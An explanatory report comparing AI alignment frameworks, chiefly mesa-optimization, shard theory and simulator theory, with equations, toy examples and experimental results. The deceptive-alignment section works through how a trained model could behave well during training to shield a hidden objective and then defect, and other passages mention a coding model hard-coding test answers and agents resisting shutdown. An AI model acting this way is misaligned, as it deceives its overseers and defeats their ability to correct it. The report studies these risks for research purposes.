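# Rival frameworks in AI alignment and why they rarely engage with one another

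## What is a framework in AI alignment, and why are there several?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want them to do. Alan Turing raised the worry behind it in 1951, when he wrote that thinking machines might outstrip human powers and take control. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016.

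The phrase "AI alignment" now covers several aims. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users set. Others ask whether the system makes harmful social trends worse in actual use. A third group wants to be sure that future systems more capable than humans don't pursue goals their makers would reject. Jha and colleagues point out that progress on one aim can be a setback for another. Training a model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable and may limit misinformation, but a researcher who fears an AI takeover can object that it also makes an untrustworthy system more competent. The major theories of alignment that appeared between 2019 and 2022 came mostly from people worried about takeover.

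### How a model gets its behaviour

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a sentence coded as numbers, into an output. The operations contain adjustable numbers called parameters, billions of them in a large model, and no programmer sets them by hand. Programmers instead write down an objective, which scores how well the network is doing, and choose a learning algorithm that searches for parameters with a good score. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. It works out, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats:

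θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the error (or "loss"), ∇L for the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, and η for the size of the step.

In reinforcement learning, the system chooses actions, and a numerical score called the reward takes the place of a correct answer. The rule by which the system picks an action in each situation is its policy. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example of how this can go wrong. An agent learns to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. "Go to the door" and "go to the red thing" therefore earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. The rewards alone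 do not determine which policy the agent has learned, and much of alignment theory is an attempt to explain what does.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training that adapts a trained model to a particular use. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built to follow instructions, human labellers wrote sample answers and marked which of several outputs they preferred, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on the results. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) describes this method as the most popular way of correcting a model from its outputs alone.

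### Frameworks, agendas, hypotheses and techniques

A framework is a connected set of concepts and claims about how AI systems work or what aligning them requires. It usually has a few main authors and its own vocabulary. One example is mesa-optimization, which Hubinger and colleagues themselves call a framework. They distinguish what training selected a system to do from what the system itself is searching for, if it is searching for anything.

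A research agenda differs from a framework in that it is a plan of work. Vanessa Kosoy has developed both. She leads the "learning-theoretic agenda", a programme that seeks provable guarantees for safe agents, and with Alexander Appel she originated infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework for how an agent can learn and decide. Usually a framework motivates an agenda, but Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* explains that this framework developed out of the agenda. A reader could accept the mathematics and still doubt that the guarantees will arrive in time to be useful, or could want guarantees and look for them with other mathematics.

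A hypothesis is a single claim that observation could disprove. For example, the linear representation hypothesis is that a network stores a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Some evidence supports this, such as the finding, cited by Reis and La Cava, that simple models trained on the activations of a middle layer can recover the locations of cities. A technique is a procedure, such as pushing a model's output towards some concept by adding a "steering vector" to its activations as it runs. A technique is judged by whether it works, and Reis and La Cava warn that steering is less reliable on inputs unlike the ones that produced the vector.

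Writers in the field rarely distinguish between these words. *Disagreements about Alignment*, a forum essay on how the field might settle its disputes, uses "framework" as a catch-all for theories, agendas and paradigms. This loose usage can make a plan's failure look like a refutation of the concepts behind it, or a technique's success look like evidence for whatever its inventors happened to believe.

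### Schools, and the lack of a paradigm

Much of the theory appears on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. According to the EA Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog and forum about rationality, in March 2009. The LessWrong team launched the AI Alignment Forum in October 2018 as a hub for technical alignment research. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) hoped the site would make it easier for newcomers to get started.

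Adam Shimi, who has written about how alignment researchers produce knowledge, says that readers use the author's name and a few keywords to assign a new alignment post to a school, such as Paul Christiano's kind of research or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on "embedded agency" (agents that are part of the world they reason about). By contrast, a paper in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are, may prove that a problem needs at least a certain number of steps or give a faster algorithm for it. Anyone with basic training knows how to interpret either result without looking at who wrote the paper.

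Shimi took the contrast from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used "paradigm" for an achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems. Newton's *Opticks* was one. Kuhn also used the word more widely, for everything a scientific community shares, from theories and instruments to values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* separates the two senses. In either sense, a community with a paradigm can do what Kuhn called normal science. Its members can stop arguing about foundations and use methods they all accept to work on puzzles they have a reasonable chance of solving.

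Before Newton, students of light had no such thing. One school thought light was particles that bodies give off, another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third thought the eye gave off something too. Each emphasized the phenomena its own theory explained best and patched up or postponed the rest. According to Kuhn, the study of electricity went through a similar period in the early eighteenth century. Some experimenters believed electricity was a fluid, so they tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than any other argument to win over the rest of the field, although his theory still could not account for every case of electrical repulsion.

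People who call alignment "pre-paradigmatic" mean that no work has yet united the field as Franklin's united the study of electricity. The term is common, and the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* uses it to explain why the forum exists. People differ on how much disagreement it implies. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, written for people entering agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), says that researchers broadly agree on the problems and lack only agreed concepts, theories and methods. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* borrows a stronger definition from the American Psychological Association, under which a pre-paradigmatic science has no consensus even about the nature of its subject. The stronger definition seems closer to the truth for alignment as a whole, given how many meanings of "alignment" Jha and colleagues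 found. Standards of evidence are also unsettled. As late as July 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposed, as new rules for the field, that researchers should preregister their studies and keep their claims in proportion to their evidence.

Kuhn's account explains why there should be several schools, but not why they would ignore one another. Most of the early electrical experimenters read each other's works, and writers on optics before Newton often addressed rival schools as much as nature. Progress was slow partly because people spent so much effort on those arguments. If alignment frameworks really do rarely engage with one another, they depart from Kuhn's pattern, and calling the field "pre-paradigmatic" does not explain why.

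### Why no framework has displaced the others

There are several frameworks partly because "alignment" leaves a good deal for each researcher to fill in. Shimi reduced the problem to the phrase "make AIs well-behaved" and noted that both halves are vague. "AIs" stands for whatever systems people end up building, and "well-behaved" for whatever people really want from them. Some research defines one of these terms, some explores what a definition implies, and some proposes solutions once both are fixed. A theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann is an example of the last kind. It assumes that the AI is a reinforcement learner and that good behaviour means acting on the values that human conduct reveals. They showed that conduct alone does not reveal those values, even with a preference for simple explanations, because very different combinations of values and irrationality produce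 the same actions. A reader who knows the two assumptions can see what the theorem rules out, regardless of who wrote it.

On this view, two frameworks may differ because their authors filled in the blanks differently, and they may disagree less than they seem to. Shimi did not want the field to settle on one paradigm yet, because a paradigm for a deep notion such as agency might take decades to mature, and fixing the terms of the problem now would mean guessing at them. One commenter replied that a scheme for fitting several paradigms together was already an attempt to make the field paradigmatic, and Shimi largely agreed. He also conceded that John Wentworth's research on abstraction, the source of one of the five frameworks, did not fit any of his categories.

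Another reason there are several frameworks is that experiments may not settle which one is right. When two theories in physics predict different results, physicists can run the experiment, and over time one theory loses its followers. *Disagreements about Alignment* argues that alignment researchers cannot count on this, because the predictions that divide them most concern AI systems at least as capable as humans across many domains, and there may be no second attempt if the first such system goes wrong. How much experiments can settle therefore depends on how far results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Views range from the claim that a method that works on weaker systems will also work on stronger ones, which would make alignment an ordinary experimental science, to the claim that success on weaker systems tells researchers nothing about stronger ones. Most people hold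 different views somewhere in between, so the same experiment can persuade some researchers and not others.

This argument is stronger for complete plans to align a superhuman system than for frameworks. Several frameworks include claims about what ordinary training produces or what a language model is, and researchers can look for evidence on those claims in existing models.

### Five frameworks, 2019 to 2022

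The five appeared within about three years.

- **June 2019, mesa-optimization.** Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, about trained models that themselves search for ways to score well on some objective. They hoped their terms would replace an older vocabulary of "optimization daemons", which they thought misleading.
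- **2020, infra-Bayesianism.** Kosoy and Appel began publishing their theory of learning and decision under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. It deals with agents whose hypotheses may not include the truth.
- **From about 2020, natural abstractions.** In a long run of posts on abstraction, John Wentworth developed the idea that many different learning systems would come to summarise the world in the same ways.
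- **2022, shard theory.** Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, starting from a post on human values, described a trained agent as a collection of learned influences on behaviour, each active in certain contexts.
- **2022, simulator theory.** A writer under the pseudonym janus published the essay "Simulators", which treats a language model as a predictor of text that can bring many different characters into being.

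This report examines the claim that these frameworks grew up in parallel and that their authors and followers seldom compared them. So far this is only a claim, though people in the field have made similar ones. Gavin, who helped compile a 2023 index of active safety agendas, wrote that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that researchers had no common knowledge of what others were doing, or of which ideas people had dropped or renamed, and why. Reis and La Cava describe limited communication between researchers who study what models do and those who study their inner workings, which is a different division from the one between the five frameworks. For evidence, they quote complaints from earlier reviews. Neither they nor Gavin counted citations or collaborations.

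Even if the claim is right, the lack of comparison may have done little harm. In 1759, after most electricians had accepted Franklin's theory, Robert Symmer proposed that electricity was two fluids rather than one. Electricians took sides for many years, but they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both camps kept using Franklin's work. Some alignment frameworks may also be impossible to distinguish by experiment, or may be about different things. Others may make conflicting predictions, in which case the lack of comparison would matter.

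## What do mesa-optimization and shard theory say training produces?

As the maze with the red doors illustrates, researchers can't tell from a good training score which computation a network has learned. Mesa-optimization and shard theory are both about which computation is likely. Researchers who work with mesa-optimization worry that the network may be searching for ways to achieve an objective, possibly the wrong one. Shard theorists think that any planning grows out of simpler learned influences on behaviour.

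### Search inside a trained network

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective that the system itself represents. The definition depends on how the system works, so behaviour alone cannot satisfy it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a suitable shape, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Most image classifiers don't search in this sense either.

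A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves is an optimizer by design. The worry is about a network that comes to do something similar only because training found that it works. There would then be two optimizers. The learning algorithm is the base optimizer, and its criterion is the base objective, for example expected reward. The network is the mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as a counterpart to "meta"), and its criterion is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective. Nobody writes the mesa-objective, which is whatever the base optimizer happened to find that performed well in training. Hubinger and colleagues express the relationship as one maximization inside another:

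θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

In the first half, training selects the parameters θ whose policy does best by the base objective. In the second half, a network with parameters θ selects the policy π that does best by its own objective, the mesa-objective O_mesa. Because O_mesa does not appear in the first half, training constrains it only through the behaviour it leads to.

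This gives two alignment problems. Outer alignment means getting the base objective to match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. Suppose programmers reward a robot for clean floors, which is what they want, but the robot's mesa-objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to collect dust is to clean the floor, so the robot does well. Later it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective on past data but not in general.

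"Risks from Learned Optimization" predicts that learned optimizers will often pursue proxies for the objective they were trained on, because the training data may fit many objectives equally well and because a proxy saves computation. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people care directly about food and pain. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. The paper presents evolution as an analogy and says it probably won't hold up under close scrutiny.

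### When would training favour search?

In 2019, developers typically used far more computation to train a model than to run it. Hubinger and colleagues thought this favoured doing most of the work during training, which would produce a network of well-tuned heuristics (rules of thumb) with no search in it. This approach works less well as the network faces more varied situations, and they gave a toy model to explain why.

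Let P be the optimization power available in training, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to cut the set of candidate solutions in half. Let N be the number of different situations, each needing a policy of its own. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that then contributes x bits every time the network runs. It has to divide what remains among the N situations, so each one gets

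(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best choice of x is 1, so training does nearly everything in advance. With ten situations it is 5, and with twenty or more it is 10, so all of P goes into building the search. The model assumes that a search procedure is equally hard to find however varied the environment is, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that it makes several questionable simplifications.

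They also argued that a network might learn to search even if it only ever saw one maze. Learning algorithms tend to find compact solutions, and for a long enough maze, a general procedure for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn. Memory and large capacity should also make search more likely, as should any task that involves predicting people, since people plan and a network that can model planning may be able to use the same computation for its own planning.

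Other factors make training less likely to produce search. Penalties on running time favour heuristics, and a built-in search procedure reduces the need to learn one. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, so it can reach a search algorithm only if each intermediate network does a little better than the last, and a partial search algorithm may not improve performance.

These considerations aren't enough to predict what training will produce. Some critics of the theory expected training to favor heuristics because search takes a lot of computation. That objection is now weaker in one way, since developers have language models reason at length before they answer. But a model can use a lot of computation at run time without searching for ways to achieve an objective of its own.

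### The argument for deceptive alignment

The framework is best known for the argument that a network with the wrong objective could behave well throughout training because of that objective.

1. Training produces a mesa-optimizer with a proxy objective.
2. As training continues in varied environments, the network needs information about the base objective in order to keep scoring well. This information may change the network's own objective. It may instead enter the network's model of the world, like any other fact, and leave the objective as it was.
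3. Suppose the objective covers events beyond the next parameter update, and the network's model of the world includes the fact that poor scores lead to modification. Then scoring well now protects the proxy objective from change.
4. The network scores well whatever its objective is, so training has little reason to alter that objective, which "crystallizes".
5. Once the threat of modification goes away, or the network's model wrongly indicates that it has, the network starts acting on the proxy.

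Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, and the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after the first two. If the agent goes to B during training, the update gives it the base objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. More generally, waiting gives the agent one visit to B for every episode after training ends, so waiting is the better strategy whenever there are at least two such episodes.

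The example assumes that the agent knows all this. It is much less certain that real training would produce such an agent, and Hubinger and colleagues distinguished what is possible from what is likely. They could not say what would lead to an objective that extends across parameter updates, but thought the most plausible cause was a training setup that rewarded planning across episodes. They did think there were more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment, because most objectives that fit the training data are proxies. But learning algorithms find some solutions far more easily than others, so a large number of possible proxies does not by itself make a proxy likely.

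### Shards

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner approached the question through human psychology. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system. Credit assignment, the process that works out what to change after a reward, then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. This creates an influence on the person's decisions that becomes active in similar situations. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard.

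Their longest example is about a baby and some juice. The baby starts with a reflex to grab and drink any juice in front of her. As her brain learns to predict her surroundings, it builds a rough model of the room. One day, when the model places juice behind her, she happens to turn around. The juice is now in front of her, so she grabs it and drinks, and the sugar triggers reward. Credit assignment strengthens both the grabbing and the tendency to turn around when her model places juice behind her. After many such episodes, her brain has learned a crude kind of planning, in which she makes a movement if her model predicts that it will bring juice into view.

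The baby is acquiring other shards at the same time, and they can conflict. If there is also a friendly adult in the room and she keeps turning between the juice and the adult, she gets neither, so learning tends to remove this dithering. Pope and Turner describe the way shards combine into one plan as bidding. An active juice shard raises the probability of plans that, according to her world model, involve drinking juice, and it may lower the probability of others. Bidding doesn't require a shard to have beliefs or a strategy, and Pope and Turner estimated that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is.

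In a 2023 interview on AXRP, an alignment research podcast, Pope said that values influence both which plans people think of and how they rank them. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks first of the fire brigade, and is unlikely to think of an explosion that throws her body clear, though that would also get her out.

Shard theorists apply all this to AI because they believe that people and AI systems learn in similar ways. The overview *Shard Theory* describes a research programme on how reinforcement schedules relate to the values that agents learn, with predictions about both people and trained models. Pope told AXRP that human learning and deep learning are both mostly prediction, with a little reinforcement. He concluded that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values the way people do. He compared this to copying a painting by hand, which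 reproduces the visible details less exactly than a photograph but may also capture the texture of the brushwork, which nobody had thought to specify.

Much therefore depends on how similar the two processes are. Pope and Turner argue that the genome can't directly specify values about learned concepts, such as death, because it can't encode where in the brain each concept will end up. One reader objected that political attitudes are partly heritable. When the same reader made a similar point, Turner replied that genes can affect how well a brain region learns, or how its neurons first connect, without encoding what it learns. This answers the objection, but it also means that genes can shape human values in a way that might have no equivalent in an artificial network.

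### What reward does to a network

Shard theory is closely associated with the slogan "reward is not the optimization target". The easiest way to understand it is to look at how a simple policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, uses reward. After an episode it changes the parameters like this:

θ ← θ + η Σ_t G_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action the agent took, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability the network gave that action. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) makes the action more likely in that situation. G_t is the total reward from step t onwards, and it multiplies the gradient.

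Take an agent at a junction, with a single parameter θ that sets its probability of turning left to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the probability is 50%. The agent turns left and gets a reward of 1. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5, so with a step size of 1 the parameter rises to 0.5 and the probability of turning left rises to about 62%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 73%, and a reward of 0 would have left it alone. (Practical algorithms usually subtract the reward they expected, so that only better-than-expected outcomes make an action more likely.)

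Reward only scales the change to the network here. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent it anywhere. Some systems do train an extra output to predict future reward, but predicting reward is not the same as having it as a goal. Turner says that reward "chisels" computations into a network. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever computations led the robot to recognise the rubbish and pick it up. If the robot wasn't already choosing actions to get the button pressed, the update has no computation of that kind to strengthen.

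Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these agents need not want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Hubinger and colleagues had made much the same point about objectives that fit the training data equally well. Neither framework implies that an agent will pursue its reward signal just because it was trained with one.

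The equation shows only that a network need not have reward as its goal. Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent has no built-in model of its environment, and critics point out that an agent that plans by predicting reward does optimize for it. Language models are another difficulty because they learn the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that it can strengthen. Turner conceded this in 2025 and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He doesn't count it as reward-seeking when a coding model writes the expected answers to a test directly into its program, because the model might find this unintended way to pass without caring about the reward signal.

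### What happens when the object moves?

Suppose a trainer rewards an agent for reaching a coin that is always in the top right corner of a maze during training. The trainer then moves the coin to the middle.

Someone using the mesa-optimization framework would first ask whether the agent searches. If it does, its objective could be reaching the coin or reaching the corner, since both earned the same reward. An agent with the first objective will find the coin wherever it is, while one with the second will walk past the coin and take an efficient route to the empty corner, even in mazes it has never seen. If the agent only has a learned tendency to go up and right, it may get stuck in a dead end. Deceptive alignment doesn't apply here, because a small maze agent has no model of its own training.

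A shard theorist would ask which computations were active when the reward came. Before every reward, the agent had been moving up and right, and in the last few steps it had also been moving towards a nearby coin. Training would have strengthened both tendencies. Once the coin is moved, the agent may therefore collect it if it lies close to the agent's path and otherwise carry on to the corner. The same agent would then appear to have different goals depending on where it starts.

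An observer could look for this dependence on the situation, but neither finding it nor failing to find it would settle which framework is right. A mesa-optimizer might value both the coin and the corner and count distance against each, and it would then change destination in the same way. Shard theory also allows one shard to be so strong that it always determines the behavior, in which case the destination would not change. Turner later took part in a very similar maze experiment and interpreted the results as evidence for several situational shards.

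### No agreed test for search

To tell which kind of agent training has produced, someone would need to recognise search inside a network. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and gave this as one reason for offering arguments instead of experiments. They were also unsure whether search was necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives.

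Since then, people have used the word in very different ways. Some forum commenters count every large language model since GPT-3 as a mesa-optimizer because it can learn from examples in its prompt. Others reserve "search" for a program that lists possible actions and evaluates their consequences, and still others use it for a general method of solving problems by working from their constraints. A claim that training will or won't produce mesa-optimizers could be true under one definition and false under another.

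The clearest evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that repeats its computation several times before each move but has no built-in planner. Their working test for planning was whether an agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

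To look for plans, Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's activations at each square. These predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square much better than classifiers that saw only the board. Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network sometimes began with an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. The researchers could steer what the agent did by altering the plan inside the network.

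Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the algorithm in a network of the same type. The network stores its plan in particular sets of activations, with one or more for each direction of movement. Learned weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it, so another can replace it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. To check their account, they wiped the memory of 37 randomly chosen sets that carried the plan, and the network's success rate fell by 41%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 sets that carried no plan.

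They concluded that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The network plans, though nobody programmed it to, and its objective differs a little from the reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the values the network assigns to routes don't account for length. It usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects to the target first.

This detail makes it less clear that the network meets the original definition, which requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. The preference for short routes is built into how the search works, not into any score. A shard theorist could also point out that the whole mechanism consists of small local rules, and that the competition between routes somewhat resembles bidding. Still, the result is strong evidence against the idea that model-free training produces only reflexes. Taufeeque and colleagues say it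 is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

### How do shards become agents?

Shard theory has a different gap in its explanation. It begins with very simple shards, such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", and ends with shards that negotiate over the agent's future and that an observer would do best to treat as rational agents with beliefs and desires. One critic asked how the simple shards become the sophisticated ones. Alignment researchers already expected AI to start as a bag of heuristics and end as a capable agent, but they didn't know how it got from one to the other. By this critic's account, shard theory leaves the same question open about the shards inside the network.

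Another critic complained that shard theory wasn't a theory or even a hypothesis, because many machine-learning researchers already assumed that networks were sets of heuristics. He thought the interesting question was how simple shards combine into larger, more goal-directed ones. Turner agreed there was a substantial gap, and said he was trying to write pseudocode for how an agent made of shards would plan and reflect. He rejected the comparison with a set of heuristics, which to him suggested shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory is about how interlocking pieces gradually build intelligence. The juice example explains the first part of that process, but not how a shard would come to model other shards and bargain with them.

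Recent experiments show that agents do learn proxies of the kind both theories predict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested agents on levels where the true goal and a proxy required different behavior. Where agents scored badly on the true goal, they tended to score well on the proxy, so they had kept their skills but were applying them to the wrong goal. Training had never used the proxy as a reward.

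In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked how such goals depend on an agent's history. They trained 108 maze agents to reach coloured shapes. Twelve learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned one goal and then a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

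The choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as depending only on the difference between their scores. The scores correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of held-out pairs. Training didn't require this consistency, since an agent could have earned full reward and still chosen erratically between new objects. One would expect consistent preferences from an agent with an objective, but they don't show that the agent searches.

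The way the preferences formed looks more like shard theory. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the agent had trained on a second goal without them. When the two goals shared a feature, its value grew and the agent learned to value the new feature much less. A model based only on the last goal predicted the agents' choices less well than one based on the whole training history. The order of the goals mattered less, since a model that ignored it did nearly as well as the full one. Shape also mattered more than colour, a known bias of this type of network. Shard theory predicts that an agent's choice will depend on things like which object is closer, but the scores can't show whether it did, because they average each pair over 100 mazes.

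The evidence is thinner for language models. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, say there is still no established way to attribute goals to an AI agent. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigate a grid to a goal square. The agent fetched the key every time a locked door blocked the way. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They could also decode a rough map of the grid, and plans several moves long, from the model's activations.

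A shard theorist might attribute the pickup of the useless key to a leftover influence that activates when a key appears. The experiment can't establish that, because the prompt included an explanation of what keys are for, and a model trained on many texts about games may have the player pick up the key only because that is how such texts usually continue.

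## What does simulator theory say a language model is?

An agent that picks up a useless key may only be doing what players do in stories, without the model having any goal of its own. In "Simulators", an essay from September 2022, janus developed this idea into a general theory of base models, which developers have trained only to predict text (janus calls them all "GPT"). A base model learns rules for how different kinds of text continue. These rules can produce characters who have goals, but janus argued that the goals belong to the characters, not the model. In this theory, the model is a simulator, and the characters and anything else its predictions produce are simulacra.

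### From predicting to simulating

At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Suppose that in some context the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average loss is

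−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is 0.7, so the model does best by matching the frequencies in its data, even when "yes" is false or would not help the speaker.

The people whose words make up the training data want incompatible things and often pursue them badly. Some of the text, like the year in a timestamp, isn't written in pursuit of any goal. Janus concluded that a single goal is a poor description of such data, and therefore of the model that predicts it best.

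A program generates text by picking a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, running the model on the result, and repeating. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which also govern how one state leads to the next. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, even though the laws of physics governed everything the student did. Similarly, a wrong answer may reflect the character that the prompt set up, and a different prompt may get the right answer from the same model. Janus cited a result in which just reordering the examples in a prompt improved benchmark accuracy by up to 30%.

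The central claim, which Janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. A better predictor doesn't necessarily produce more competent characters, because it also predicts incompetent characters more accurately.

Alignment researchers had previously sorted AI into types such as agents, oracles and tools. An agent acts to achieve an objective, as AlphaGo does when it plays to win at Go. *Janus simulators*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines an oracle as an AI that answers a question and then waits for the next one. A tool, such as Google Maps, does one particular task. Janus thought GPT could act like any of these, given the right prompt, but was none of them. It isn't an oracle, for instance, because its training rewards it for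 predicting what people would write, including their mistakes.

Janus objected to calling GPT an agent whose only goal is to predict text or play roles well, because this leads to dubious predictions. If GPT were such an agent, it would steer conversations towards predictable text, try to become a better predictor and resist shutdown. Its training encourages none of this. During training, GPT only predicts text that already exists, and its output never affects which text it has to predict next, so training doesn't favour outputs for their consequences.

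This argument is about what training rewards, but the network may learn something else, as in the maze with the red doors. Janus acknowledged this in the essay, describing GPT as a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned" and leaving open whether a predictive model could have a mesa-objective of its own. In a footnote, janus used the same point to distinguish the thesis, which is about an ideal predictor that takes on the training objective, from shard theory, which is about agents that don't.

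### The prompt as evidence

One interpretation of the theory uses Bayes' rule and treats the prompt as evidence about which character is speaking. The model's prediction is then an average over possible characters c, weighted by how probable each one is given the text so far:

P(next token | text) = Σ_c P(c | text) × P(next token | c, text)

Suppose a prompt leaves two candidates, a helpful expert with probability 0.9 and a prankster with probability 0.1. The next line of the text is five times likelier to come from the prankster. The prankster's probability rises to

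(0.1 × 5) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5) = 0.5 / 1.4 ≈ 0.36

A second such line raises it to about 0.74, so a few odd lines can change who seems to be speaking, even after a prompt that strongly favoured someone else. The equation describes how the text behaves, but the network may contain nothing like a list of characters.

### Does the network really run a simulation?

The word "simulator" has caused a long argument. One critic, in a later review of the essay, took the word to imply that GPT predicts text by modelling the process that produced the text and stepping that process forward in time. He argued that GPT often can't work this way. For example, a document might give a hash, a short code that is easy to compute from a piece of text but practically impossible to reverse, and then the original text. The writer had the text all along, but a model has to predict it from the hash. That is a hard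 mathematical problem, and simulating the writer doesn't help solve it.

The essay's defenders replied that the simulation is in the text. Each new token is one step, the model is the rule for taking that step, and the theory explains almost nothing about how the network computes it. The critic then doubted that the theory ruled anything out, since AlphaZero, a program that looks ahead through possible moves in games such as chess, would seem to be a simulator too. One defender answered that a base model carries on like whoever wrote the prompt, but you can't give AlphaZero the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen and have it carry on like him, because its training favours winning moves regardless of who was playing. Another defender's rule of thumb was to work out what real process probably produced the text so far and expect what that process would write next. The rule fails when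 the process could do something the model can't, such as factoring an enormous number.

The defenders' reading seems closer to what janus meant, and it does yield loose predictions about base models. Some people drew the stronger conclusion that a model which simulates people can never outperform them. Models now outperform people at many tasks, so that conclusion was wrong, but it was never part of the theory. Janus had argued that a model could outperform the people it simulates, because it can learn more from a whole dataset than any one person in it knew.

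### Role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), published in *Nature* that November, recasts the theory as a way of talking about chatbots without treating them as people. The paper cites "Simulators" and seems to share authors with it. According to a forum commenter, janus is two people named Kyle and Laria, and Shanahan's co-authors are Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar view separately. Soon after GPT-3 came out in 2020, he compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents, and janus quoted him.

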